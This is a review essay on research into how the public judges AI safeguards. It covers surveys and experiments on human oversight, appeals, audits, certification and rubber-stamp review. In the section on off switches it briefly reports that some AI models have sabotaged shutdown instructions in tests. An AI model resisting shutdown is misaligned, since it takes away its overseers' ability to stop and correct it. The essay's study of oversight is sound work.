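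Independence in a regulator attracts less support outside the United States. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). The survey ran between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Respondents rated five possible regulators separately, and a dedicated, independent AI regulator came last, one point behind the industry itself.

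| Survey | What people had to decide | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Who should test AI systems before release (several answers allowed) | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Sargent and colleagues | Whom they trust most to "manage and operate" advanced AI | "None of the above", then multinational and public-private partnerships |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Who should regulate AI (each rated separately) | International law 76%, co-regulation 71%, government or existing regulators 69%, industry 65%, independent AI regulator 64% |
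| AI Policy Institute | Who should lead on safety standards | Government 62%, companies 24% |
| Verasight | Who should have the final say in safety disputes | Government 49%, not sure 35%, companies 15% |
| Just Capital | Who should monitor AI safety (one answer) | Agency like the FDA 23%, not sure 20%, industry coalition 18% |

Few Americans would leave safety to each company alone. How people rank the alternatives depends on the task, the other options in the survey, and the country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that people in Southeast Asia have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while Europeans and North Americans are more skeptical.

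### Government rules against company rules

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and had to choose between the two in each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

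Proposals for safety beat proposals for innovation by 12 percentage points. Proposals written by governments beat those written by technology firms by only about a quarter as much. The preference for governments came from respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, while Brazilians slightly favored technology firms and respondents in India and South Africa had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, the pooled sample had no clear preference between governments and firms.

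Respondents picked whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, an advantage of about 12 points over the second, which is as large as the advantage safety had over innovation. This doesn't bias the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions, but it suggests that many people cared little about who wrote the rules. Carelessness explains only part of this apparent indifference, since about 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but preferences were only slightly stronger among those who passed.

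The experiment also hints at how people treat announced safeguards. If respondents doubted that technology firms would write rules that really protect people, a safety purpose should have counted for much less when firms wrote them. It counted for only one or two points less, so people apparently took the stated purpose nearly at face value, whoever wrote the rules. But they may have just accepted the premise of a hypothetical question, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask who would check that anyone followed the rules.

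### From wanting a safeguard to accepting a system

Someone who wants all AI systems audited may still refuse to use an audited one. The Melbourne and KPMG study comes closest to measuring whether safeguards would affect people's willingness to use AI. It asked people whether they agreed that they would be "more willing to trust" an AI system under each of eight conditions, and on average 83% agreed. Agreement was 86% for a right to opt out of having one's data used and 84% for the ability of humans to correct, override or challenge the system's output. It was lowest, at 74%, for assurance by an independent third party, which is odd given the strong support for independent review in American polls.

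Seven of the eight conditions scored between 82% and 86%, so people probably approved of nearly everything on the list without weighing one condition against another. People who said such assurances would make them "more willing" to trust AI may also still be unwilling to trust it. Growing demand for safeguards can be a sign of growing worry. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share who said such assurances would make them more willing to trust AI rose from 72% to 80%, while the share who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 50% to 41%.

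People may also want a human involved for reasons other than catching errors. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) describes a Johns Hopkins University survey in which more than 73% of 2,122 US adults wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits. A doctor who talks to patients but never corrects a treatment plan might satisfy some respondents.

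In a Just Capital survey, 72% of respondents supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully. But only 55% said a pause would increase their trust in AI models, and most of those said "a little". At least one in six respondents therefore supported a pause or slowdown without expecting it to increase their trust.

The AI Policy Institute found a larger effect when it asked about a more concrete case, a data center in the respondent's area. Given a choice between banning the data center and allowing it with no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred the ban and 21% would allow it. When the data center came with "guardrails", support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% would allow it. Nothing in the question indicated whether the guardrails would work. But the guardrails included job protections such as retraining as well as safety requirements, so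 we can't attribute the change to the safety requirements alone.

These opinions are also fairly unstable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interviewed largely the same Americans in February–March and again in June–July. Opposition to new local data centers rose from 49% to 61%, and the correlation between people's answers in the two rounds was only 0.55.

### Telling a working safeguard from a nominal one

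None of these questions tested whether people could distinguish safeguards that work from those that exist only on paper. The AI Policy Institute's most popular proposal, supported by 86%, was a "guaranteed" off switch for the most powerful AI systems, but the question didn't specify a mechanism. Either a switch that cuts the power to one data center or a tested method of stopping every copy of a model could be called an off switch. The institute notes that researchers treat reliable shutdown as an open problem, and that some models have sabotaged shutdown instructions in tests.

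Many people judge safeguards without knowing what they are. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, yet 43% thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate. Even if that 43% included everyone who knew of a rule, about a quarter of all respondents thought the safeguards were adequate without knowing of any such rule. These judgments correlated closely with trust in AI (0.67). The researchers conclude that effective regulation is important for adoption, but the correlation concerns only whether people believe regulation is adequate. Trusting AI may also lead people to assume that adequate rules exist.

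Companies that want to meet public expectations can also get credit for announcing safeguards. Just Capital reviewed 1,002 large US companies and found that 14% had an AI policy mentioning human oversight. It deliberately used broad criteria for this first look and counted any company that mentioned keeping humans in charge, whether or not those humans ever changed anything.

The British government commissioned Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) to learn how to talk to the public about such checks. The researchers held two rounds of online focus groups, a week apart, with 35 people, too few to estimate national opinion, but the discussions show how people reasoned. Participants mostly relied on shortcuts such as a familiar brand, a friend's recommendation or a certificate. One would not use a website without a padlock symbol because "it's not secure".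 The padlock shows only that the connection is encrypted, and a fraudulent site can have one.

Participants liked certification for the same reason. They compared it to the lion stamped on British eggs, and most were satisfied just knowing that a product was certified. They cared more about who issued the certificate than about how it was issued. They wanted an independent expert body and distrusted developers who checked their own products, but one participant described the term "trusted third party" as "wishy-washy".

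The researchers also tested the names of particular checks. How reassuring a check sounded had little to do with how rigorous it was. Participants found "safety testing", "validation" and "risk assessment" highly reassuring, "audit" moderately so, and "bias audit" and "formal verification" hardly reassuring at all. Formal verification can mean a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, which is about the strongest check possible, but participants thought the term sounded like jargon. "Validation" did better partly because its description mentioned independence.

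The researchers advised promoting "the 'who' rather than the 'what'". This is sensible for a certifier that does its job, but it would work just as well for a respected one that had become careless. Participants asked for details about many of the checks, but only after long discussion, and they already used products such as Alexa without any.

Participants were harder to satisfy about self-driving cars. Even some who were confident with technology doubted that a tested car would be safe, and many of the less confident would not trust a certified one. Some said they would consider riding in a self-driving car only after widespread public use had shown the cars to be safe.

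## Experiments that add a safeguard to a described AI system

People who say they want human oversight may still give it little weight when they judge a particular system. Waldman and Martin compared human oversight with accuracy in their vignette experiment on government decisions. The 294 people who read about a computer program's decisions gave 8,820 ratings.

Besides potholes and parole, the decisions concerned school funding, police patrols and health services. Respondents read that the program was wrong 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the time, in wording such as "patients were incorrectly denied care 10% of the time". The last sentence of the description gave one of three arrangements: the organization hired a professional to oversee the decision, it notified citizens that a computer program made the decision, or it did neither. Respondents used a slider to show how far they agreed that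 "This decision is legitimate", on a scale from −100 to +100 whose numbers they could not see.

### How many errors oversight can offset

Each additional ten percentage points of error lowered the rating by 10.80 points on average. Programs overseen by a hired professional scored 11.08 points higher than programs with notice, and programs with neither scored 23.02 points lower than those with notice. Oversight therefore raised the rating by 11.08 + 23.02 = 34.10 points compared with no safeguard, about as much as 30 additional percentage points of error lowered it (3 × 10.80 = 32.40). By these estimates, a program that is wrong 40% of the time but has professional oversight would rate slightly higher than one that is wrong 10% of the time and has neither safeguard.

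This exchange rate is an average, and ratings fell unevenly. They dropped about 18 points when the error rate rose from 10% to 20%, but only 6 points when it rose from 40% to 50%. A gain of 34 points would offset a rise in the error rate from 10% to about 37%, and would more than offset a rise from 20% to 50%.

Respondents did care about errors. Of the five error rates, only the 10% rate got a clearly positive average rating. But the gain from oversight was largest for some of the decisions where mistakes do the most harm, which Waldman and Martin had not expected. The last column of the table divides the gain by the negative effect of errors for the same kind of decision.

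| Decision | Gain from oversight over notice | Cost of 10 more percentage points of error | Extra errors that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potholes | 2.34 (not significant) | 12.07 | 2 percentage points |
| School funding | 8.68 | 10.14 | 9 |
| Police patrols | 16.77 | 10.53 | 16 |
| Health services | 12.72 | 10.26 | 12 |
| Parole | 18.98 | 11.06 | 17 |

If a parole board already notifies the public, announcing a professional overseer could therefore roughly offset the loss of perceived legitimacy from wrongly keeping a prisoner in jail in another 17% of cases.

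Another 305 people rated the same kinds of decisions made by a group of people. Their ratings averaged −8.72, compared with +8.94 for the program with a professional overseeing it. This comparison slightly favors the program, because the descriptions of human decisions mentioned no safeguard.

A larger survey on medicine also compared the effects of human involvement and AI performance. In December 2024, 3,000 US adults each evaluated twelve imaginary medical visits, choosing between them in pairs, according to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI When Clinicians Still Involved* reports that a clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit. *Patient Trust in Medical AI* reports that, compared with AI that did worse than a general practitioner, AI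 as good as one raised the likelihood by 19.1%, and AI as good as a specialist by 24.8%. A clinician's presence therefore had about the same effect as improving a substandard system to a general practitioner's level. Performance mattered most overall, though *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* adds the condition that the information was "available and salient", which it seldom is for a real patient.

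### Whether respondents expected the professional to fix the errors

Stating the error rate did not settle whether respondents valued oversight for its own sake. Waldman and Martin's descriptions mentioned the error rate before the professional, so respondents could naturally take a figure such as 30% as the program's own rate and assume that the professional would lower it. If so, they were rating what they took to be a more accurate system. The design can't rule this out, because no description gave the error rate after the professional's work.

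The size of the effects limits how much this reading can explain. The average description had 30% errors. At 10.80 points per step, a professional who caught every error would raise ratings by 32.4 points, slightly less than the full 34-point gain over having no safeguard. (Ratings fell faster at low error rates, so catching most of the errors might be enough.) But 23 of the 34 points came from notice, which corrects nothing by itself. Oversight added the other 11 points, equivalent to cutting the error rate by about ten percentage points, and a professional could plausibly catch a third of the errors. The rival reading could therefore account for all of the difference between oversight and notice, but it explains much less of the gain from notice.

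If people did expect corrections, oversight should have helped most for the programs with the most errors. A professional who catches half the mistakes lowers the error rate by 5 percentage points when a program is wrong 10% of the time, and by 25 points when it is wrong half the time. Waldman and Martin expected safeguards to soften the penalty for errors, but they don't report whether the gain from oversight grew with the error rate. Researchers could probably check this with the existing ratings. A new experiment could test it better by telling participants the error rate before and after review, and including cases where the two are the same.

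It is also not certain what respondents read. The article's sample description has "a professional", but its list of wordings has "a privacy professional", who would have no obvious skill in deciding parole. If respondents saw the longer version, they are less likely to have expected many corrections.

### When the same safeguards did not help companies

In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) used the same scale for companies' decisions and got a different result. They ran nine surveys of 384 to 538 respondents each. The surveys described decisions about which ads people see, which songs an app suggests, which videos a platform removes, whom a company hires and which insurance claims it pays, but gave no error rates. In some surveys, respondents learned the outcome for one person, such as whether an applicant was hired. In some, they learned that the decision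 rested partly on that person's online activity, the day of the week, or race and ethnicity.

Four of the surveys included a safeguard. The table gives each one's score relative to mere notice that a computer program made the decision.

| Safeguard | Decision only (Survey 5) | With basis of decision (Survey 6) | With outcome and basis (Survey 8) | With outcome (Survey 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a review board | +4.54* | +1.10 | +1.65 | +8.33* |
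| Yearly outside audit for bias | −3.01* | +1.40 | +2.15 | +2.96* |
| Professional overseer | −6.49* | −2.78 | +0.28 | −0.44 |
| Impact assessment | −6.58* | −1.83 | −2.02 | −4.61* |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

In Survey 5, audits, human oversight and impact assessments all scored below notice, and only an appeal scored above it. This result, which Martin and Waldman call surprising, did not fully hold in their other surveys, where audits scored the same as notice or slightly higher and the penalty for oversight disappeared. The safer conclusion is that a professional overseer never scored above notice in any of the four surveys, but scored 11 points above it in the government study.

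An appeal helped most when the outcome was bad for the person. Decisions with a bad outcome averaged −4.07 without a safeguard and +17.89 with an appeal. After a good outcome, an appeal raised the average only from 33.23 to 35.83, which makes sense because people who got the job have nothing to appeal. But respondents did not learn how often the review board changed a decision, so the description would also have fit a board that rejected every appeal.

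Offering an appeal did little to excuse a decision that people knew had used race. Such decisions averaged −34.09 without an appeal and −31.94 with one, a difference that could easily be chance. In the surveys that also gave an outcome, an appeal raised ratings of these decisions by about ten points, but they stayed far below zero even when the outcome was good.

### Why the two studies disagree

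The choice of baseline explains only part of the difference between the two studies' results. In the government study, oversight produced a 34-point gain over an organization that openly does nothing, but it also produced an 11-point gain over notice, the baseline that the company study also used.

Differences in stakes explain only part of the disagreement. People saw little point in overseeing pothole repairs, and they may feel the same about song suggestions. But the company study also covered hiring and insurance. If oversight had helped in those cases as much as it did in parole and health services, the average effect should have been positive.

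Ownership could matter too. People may see a professional on a company's payroll as someone paid to approve whatever the company does. Martin and Waldman mention that people may see such procedures as products of corporate self-interest. That fits the poor results for impact assessments, which companies carry out on themselves, better than it fits Survey 5's result for audits, which an external firm conducted.

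The wording also differed. In the company study, every safeguard followed the words "The individual is told", so a person who heard about the professional overseer also learned that the decision was automated. Oversight therefore included notice, and should have done at least as well as notice alone. The audit was described as making sure decisions "are not biased", which may have made some people think of bias.

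The best explanation seems to be that a safeguard reassures people who already see a problem and worries people who don't. In the government study, everyone had just read that the program was wrong in at least one case in ten, whereas Survey 5 gave no hint of trouble. Martin and Waldman's averages across surveys fit this idea. Where respondents read only about the decision, adding a safeguard sentence lowered the average from 25.53 to 18.58. The average rose with a safeguard where they also learned an outcome (from 14.14 to 19.26) or the basis of the decision (from −14.05 to −11.38), and it rose most where they learned both (from −20.65 to −9.84).

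These comparisons are only suggestive, because Martin and Waldman ran the surveys separately over four months and the groups may have differed in other ways. The idea also doesn't explain why oversight still did no better than notice in Survey 9, where half the outcomes were bad. However, a bad outcome isn't necessarily a mistake, and an overseer has no reason to change a correct refusal.

### Humans who make the final decision

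A "professional" who "oversees" a program has a vague role. In other experiments, respondents read that people keep the final say.

In an online experiment on nursing care plans, published in 2021, Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo found that assuring people that "humans are still in the decision loop" raised public trust in AI. People learn from this assurance that a human is involved, but not what that human achieves.

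Waldman and Martin cite an experiment by Starke and Lünich as a forerunner of their own. In April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer panel each read one of three accounts of how the European Union divides its budget: politicians decide, an AI system decides, or an AI system proposes a budget and politicians pass it. All three groups saw the same budget chart.

AI alone did worst, with respondents rating its procedure 0.35 points lower than the politicians' on a five-point scale of how fair, satisfactory and appropriate it was. They were also less willing to accept the resulting budget, by about the same amount. Adding politicians to the AI system almost closed both gaps. It did not fully restore ratings of whether citizens could take part, which were 0.26 points lower than under politicians alone, though these ratings were low to begin with.

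Starke and Lünich's experiment also helps test the rival reading of the government study, that people want humans involved only because humans improve results. It asked whether the process would achieve goals such as better transport links and environmental protection. On the rival reading, people should expect better results from AI with politicians than from AI alone, but the average ratings were 3.29 and 3.15, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Yet respondents found the procedure with politicians clearly fairer and its budget clearly more acceptable, so the politicians probably added something besides better results. With fewer than 210 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a modest belief in better results. Politicians also differ from hired professionals in having a claim to decide on a budget, because voters can remove them.

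### Oversight, explanations and appeals in one loan decision

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested three safeguards together. Their 267 participants read about an AI system that had rejected Kim's application for a home or holiday loan. Each participant saw one of 24 versions, which varied whether Kim received an explanation, whether a human took part in the original decision and whether Kim could appeal. They then rated how fair the information and the procedure were.

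Yurrita and colleagues found that explanations made the information seem fairer and the chance to appeal made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed. The data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one, which is evidence that it had none. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, oversight made the process seem slightly less consistent and more open to bias.

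The kind of oversight may explain this. A bank employee looked only at cases where the AI system was unsure, so no person would see most applicants' cases, and nobody could tell whether the employee had seen Kim's. In their comments, 75 participants asked for more human involvement, including some whose version already had it. Some wanted a human to make the final decision in every case. Yurrita and colleagues note that earlier studies of mixed human and AI decisions also conflict. One found that public employees saw such decisions as fairer, while another found no benefit even when a human supervised every decision.

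The results for appeals are more worrying. One version let Kim submit objections and new information, which the same AI system would then reassess. Another gave the case to a different human, who would decide afresh on the original information. These are very different protections, but they raised the perceived fairness of the procedure by statistically indistinguishable amounts, so a bank would have gained little perceived fairness by paying for human reviewers. Participants weren't entirely misled, though. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated Kim's say in the process at −1.84 with no appeal and still below zero with either kind (−0.81 and −0.65). In another unplanned analysis, they also tended to find the human reviewer more ethical.

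### What a described safeguard can change

Describing a safeguard can change people's judgment of a decision even when nothing else about the decision changes. The German respondents accepted the same budget more readily when politicians had passed it. But human oversight does not always increase acceptance of AI. Its effect ranged from a gain of 19 points for parole to a loss of 6 for companies. Appeals have had more consistent effects, perhaps because the affected person can use them, while an overseer works out of sight.

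The size of any gain depends heavily on what researchers compare the safeguard with. Waldman and Martin's respondents read that the organization "does not notify citizens or provide oversight". When Kim had no appeal, participants learned that the bank had ruled it out to save time. Few organizations announce that they lack a safeguard. A hospital where no doctor reviews AI treatment plans will usually not mention reviews, and patients may assume that a doctor checks the plans. The closest these experiments come to comparing a safeguard with silence is across Martin and Waldman's surveys, where safeguards lowered ratings when no problem was apparent.

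How respondents encountered the safeguard also matters. Waldman and Martin's respondents read thirty descriptions in about ten minutes, one every 20 seconds, and the same few sentences kept changing, which draws attention to the changes. Kim's participants read a single case, and Yurrita and colleagues acknowledge that having no other case to compare may have weakened the effect of oversight. A real patient is more like Kim's participants, so the large effects in the government study are probably near the upper end of what announcing a safeguard could achieve.

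Waldman and Martin recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About half of those who rated the program's decisions were under 35, and the researchers did not aim for a representative sample. The German panel was unusually well educated. These samples are enough to show that a sentence about oversight can change judgments, but the trade-off of 34 points for 30 percentage points of error shouldn't be applied to the general public.

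In the government study, the sentence about a professional gained 11 points over notice, but it would have fit someone who never opened a file as well as someone who corrected every mistake. Hiring someone was therefore enough for an organization to earn the whole gain. Other experiments also describe how thorough the review is, which at least lets people distinguish a careful review from a careless one.

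## Experiments that vary how thorough the oversight is

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people care how closely a judge checks an algorithm's work. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human judge, an algorithm, or a judge who considered an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Each participant read about one kind of court, and where a judge was involved, the judge's review was either thorough or brief. A seminar notice from the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025) describes an earlier version of the study with more than 4,800 observations.

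People tend to rate a court run by an algorithm as less fair than a human one. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, called this difference the "human-AI fairness gap". In the 2026 study, having a judge review the algorithm's recommendation made the process seem as fair as purely human judging, even when the scrutiny was minimal. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

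Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn that this result raises the risk of human-washing. Suppose a court hears 1,000 bail cases a year. Cutting the judge's time on each case from half an hour to two minutes would reduce the total from 500 hours to about 33. If the public finds both approaches equally fair, the court can make this cut without losing perceived legitimacy, however many bad decisions follow.

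Participants in the brief-review version read that the review was brief, and they still found the procedure as fair as a human court. So human-washing apparently doesn't depend on hiding how little the human does, at least for judges.

### A study in which thoroughness mattered

Two of the same researchers, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, had earlier found that people do notice how much the human does. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (2023) asked 1,598 Americans about three public decisions: whether police should search everyone in a small area for weapons, whether a school should admit an applicant, and where an immigration authority should place a refugee. Each participant read about the same level of human involvement in all three settings, so nobody could compare a thorough review with a light one.

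With thorough review, the official "will always" analyze the case as well as consulting the algorithm. With light review, the decision "will usually be based on the computer algorithm alone", and the official analyzes only some cases. The official has discretion over the decision in both versions. In a third version the algorithm decides and nobody can override it, and in a fourth the official works without an algorithm. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

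| Who decides | Fairness, all settings | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official with algorithm, thorough review | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Official without algorithm | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| Official with algorithm, light review | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.83 |

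Light review scored 0.20 points higher than the algorithm alone, and thorough review scored 0.36 points higher than light review, so nearly two-thirds of the total gain came from making the review thorough. These differences are modest. Even the larger one is only about a quarter of the standard deviation that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assumed when calculating the smallest effect they could detect.

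Both studies found that light oversight is enough to bring ratings close to those of a purely human decision. In the 2023 study, though, this is partly because opposite results for two kinds of decision roughly cancel out in the average. For school admissions, people found light review clearly less fair than a human admissions board. For police searches, light review scored slightly higher than an officer working alone, but the difference could be chance. A school that replaced its board with an algorithm and an occasional human check would probably lose some perceived fairness.

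The studies disagree about whether thoroughness adds anything. I suspect much of this comes from how the studies worded their descriptions of review. A judge who reviews a case briefly has still looked at it, but under light review in the 2023 study, most cases got no human analysis. People may care more about whether a human looks at each case than about how closely. The settings also differed, and participants may give a judge more credit for a quick look than they would give a police officer. A study that described both brief review of every case and thorough review of a few, for the same decision, could separate these explanations.

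### Whether indifference to thoroughness is a mistake

Participants in the 2023 study expected thorough review to be more accurate than light review (5.20 against 5.01), which is reasonable, since a careful judge catches more errors than a hurried one, other things being equal. This expectation partly explained why they found thorough review fairer. They judged the algorithm less well, expecting it to be about as accurate as a human official, although Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a long line of research in which statistical models usually predict better than people.

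But people's dislike of leaving the decision to the algorithm alone was about as strong after the researchers adjusted for how accurate each participant expected the procedure to be. So people have some objection besides inaccuracy to a decision that no human can override, and giving a judge the final say might address that objection even if the judge doesn't spend long on the case.

People have decent reasons to care who has the final say, such as wanting someone to answer for the ruling. *Humans in the Loop*, an article in the Vanderbilt Law Review, stresses that regulators might want a human to play many different roles. It also warns that policymakers who add a human to address an algorithm's weaknesses may forget that the combination creates its own problems. A judge who is there to take responsibility may not help catch errors. Giving people the final say can even make results worse.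 In *Putting a human in the loop*, letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations increased its use but reduced accuracy.

However, the fairness gap can narrow without giving a human final authority, so that authority can't be all that matters. Chen and colleagues found that people rated an AI judge as fairer when it gave the parties a hearing or when its decisions were easier to interpret. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, found that sufficiently individualized reasons improved the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, which largely closed the gap without adding a human. People seem to want some sign that the decision-maker considered the particular case. A brief look by a judge or a letter of reasons may provide that sign, although a court could attach a well-written letter to a bad decision.

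The robot court experiments also suggest that people value human judges largely because they expect more accurate outcomes and more thorough consideration. This makes indifference to brief review harder to defend in principle, since someone who prefers human judges for their thoroughness should be disappointed by a cursory review. Perhaps participants assumed that an experienced judge can check a recommendation quickly and well. That could be true of an easy bail case, and the published summaries don't suggest that participants learned how many errors the brief review missed.

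I think the 2026 result may reflect a mixture of people being fooled and people making a considered choice to value authority over accuracy, as both the 2023 study and the research on reasons suggest. Testing this would require separating authority from attention, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach acknowledge they did not do, since every human in their study kept final control. One version of the experiment could have a reviewer who studies every case but cannot change the result, and another could have a judge who can change any result but reads nothing. If people preferred the judge even after learning that the reviewer's advice led to fewer errors, that would show that they value authority for its own sake.

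### Telling people that the human is a rubber stamp

A judge who reads nothing is close to what Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, described to some of their participants. They analyzed responses from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, who each read about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail. One version described the work as officials do it now, with delays and occasional mistakes. Another described an AI system that did it faster and more cheaply. Three more versions began with the same benefits and added a paragraph about one kind of problem:

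- *Contestability*: people cannot effectively challenge the system's decisions. In the tax version, a human auditor officially signs every assessment, but after staff cuts the auditor is a "mere rubber stamp". The AI system also handles the first review of objections, and getting a human to look requires a lawsuit.
- *Dependency*: the government cannot go back. The tax office has laid off so many auditors that the remaining specialists can hardly check or correct the system.
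- *Assessability*: nobody can tell how the system decides. Its manufacturer keeps the rules secret, and critics suspect that it favors wealthy taxpayers.

Reading only about the AI system's benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, while reading about any of the three problems lowered trust below its level when human officials did the work. The feeling of losing control, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose from 4.14 with human officials to about 4.50 when people read only about the benefits. It rose to 5.36 when they read that decisions were hard to contest, and to 5.43 for each of the other two problems. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

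In the contestability version, a human still had formal authority over every tax assessment, yet trust held up less well than it should have if a human signature were enough to satisfy people. This is some evidence that people care whether oversight works once they learn that it doesn't. In a pretest with 301 people, those who read the contestability version were less likely to believe they could effectively challenge a state decision, which suggests that they understood the problem.

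We can't tell from the experiment how much of the reaction was to the rubber stamp, because the same paragraph also mentioned staff shortages, expensive lawsuits and uncorrected errors, and ended by calling the system a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Most people would think worse of almost anything described that way. The three problems also had similar effects, which is what we would expect if participants were reacting to bad news in general. The experiment had no version in which the AI system issued assessments without any signature, so we don't know whether the public thinks a rubber stamp is better than nothing.

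A useful experiment would instead add a single neutral sentence, such as "auditors approve 99% of assessments without opening the file". I suspect this would reduce trust more than the word "brief" did in the court experiments, because people would learn what the review actually involves. "Brief" describes only how long a judge spends, so readers can still assume that the time is sufficient. If that is right, requiring courts to disclose how long reviews take would do little against human-washing, and courts would need to disclose what the reviews achieve.

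### What election audits find and how officials conduct them

Election officials face a version of this problem, because a working audit usually finds some errors and has to report them. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,000 Americans to find out whether reporting these errors lowers confidence in the result. Some respondents read only that a Democrat had won a presidential election. Others also read that an audit had left the outcome unchanged, and some of these were told that the audited count differed from the original by 0.02% or by 1%. A separate question described a candidate who had won by 1,000 votes and an audited count that differed from the original by 10, 100 or 500 votes.

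The researchers also ran a conjoint experiment that varied the size of the audit, the number of discrepancies it found, who conducted it, whether and how they reported the results, the winner's party and the office at stake. Who conducted the audit and how they announced the results mattered more to voters than the number of discrepancies, unless the discrepancies were exceptionally large. An audit that found a typical number of discrepancies raised confidence only slightly, if at all.

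Jaffe and colleagues consider these voters rational, even though they seem, like the people in the court experiments, to judge a check by its appearance and ignore its results. An election audit mainly has to establish whether the right candidate won, and ten miscounted votes don't affect the answer when the margin is 1,000. Who conducted the audit matters because voters can't recount the ballots themselves and have to decide whether to believe the people who did.

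This defense is weaker for most AI systems. A few miscounted ballots normally don't change who wins an election, but every wrongly refused benefits claim deprives someone of their benefits, even if the system gets 99% of decisions right. People who ignored small discrepancies in AI audits, as they do in election audits, would be ignoring the errors the audits were meant to find. The study doesn't show that they would do this, but it does show that officials can gain the public's confidence by changing who runs an audit and how they announce it, neither of which necessarily makes the audit better at finding errors.

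### When human involvement makes a decision less legitimate

Contrary to the assumption so far, people seem to have disliked human involvement in China's COVID-19 Health Code system, which combined an algorithm's risk assessments with officials' discretion. In a study reported in *Power in the Loop*, a paper presented at an August 2026 conference, respondents considered quarantine decisions in cases where they were confident that they posed no risk. Some read that a big-data model alone had made the final decision, others that humans had been involved. The paper reports that respondents were less likely to call the decision reasonable when officials had been involved, even after the analysis adjusted for trust in local and central government.

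Ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration were especially likely to see full automation as more legitimate, while Communist Party members tended to see it as less legitimate. The paper's explanation is that disadvantaged people expect officials to discriminate against them, while party members expect to benefit from officials' flexibility. On this account, people judge human oversight partly by how they expect officials to use it. That is sensible, because an official with discretion can make unfair decisions as well as correct them.

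The authoritarian setting may not be the only explanation. Respondents were also judging a decision they believed to be wrong. If an algorithm quarantines a healthy person and an official reviews the case and confirms the quarantine, the safeguard has failed too, and the person may suspect that the official did it on purpose. Participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, by contrast, judged the procedure without knowing the outcome of any particular case. People in democracies might also view human involvement less favorably if they judged it after it had failed them.

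American results also depend on who the human decision-maker is. In the 2023 study, participants rated police searches decided by an officer alone no fairer than those decided by an algorithm that nobody could override (4.51 and 4.50), although they clearly preferred humans for school admissions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that repeated police abuses of authority may have lowered trust in officers. In the court experiments, ACLE reports that the advantage of human judges over algorithms was smaller among Black participants than among White ones.

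Distrust of judges can't by itself explain why a judge's review only partly closed the gap among Black liberals, because they still found a purely human court fairer than a judge with an algorithm. They may have worried that the algorithm was biased and that the judge would let the bias through. This is the worry behind human-washing, so they may have judged the arrangement more as its critics would. This explanation is a guess, and results for a subgroup defined by both race and politics deserve more caution than results for the whole sample. Researchers could test it by telling participants how the algorithm's errors affect different racial groups before and after the judge's review, and seeing whether the remaining gap closes when the review removes the disparity.

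## Experiments on audits, certificates and formal proof

Some checks on software are clearly stronger than others, whereas the quality of judges' reviews is hard to compare. A certificate may confirm only that a company followed proper procedures, while a mathematical proof can rule out a particular fault in every possible case. If people respond to the strength of the evidence, a proof should persuade them more than a certificate.

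Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested this with 520 participants in Germany. Participants imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an advisor at an online bank invest as much of it as they liked. (The abstract gives the inheritance as €10,000, but the average participant invested €55,454.)

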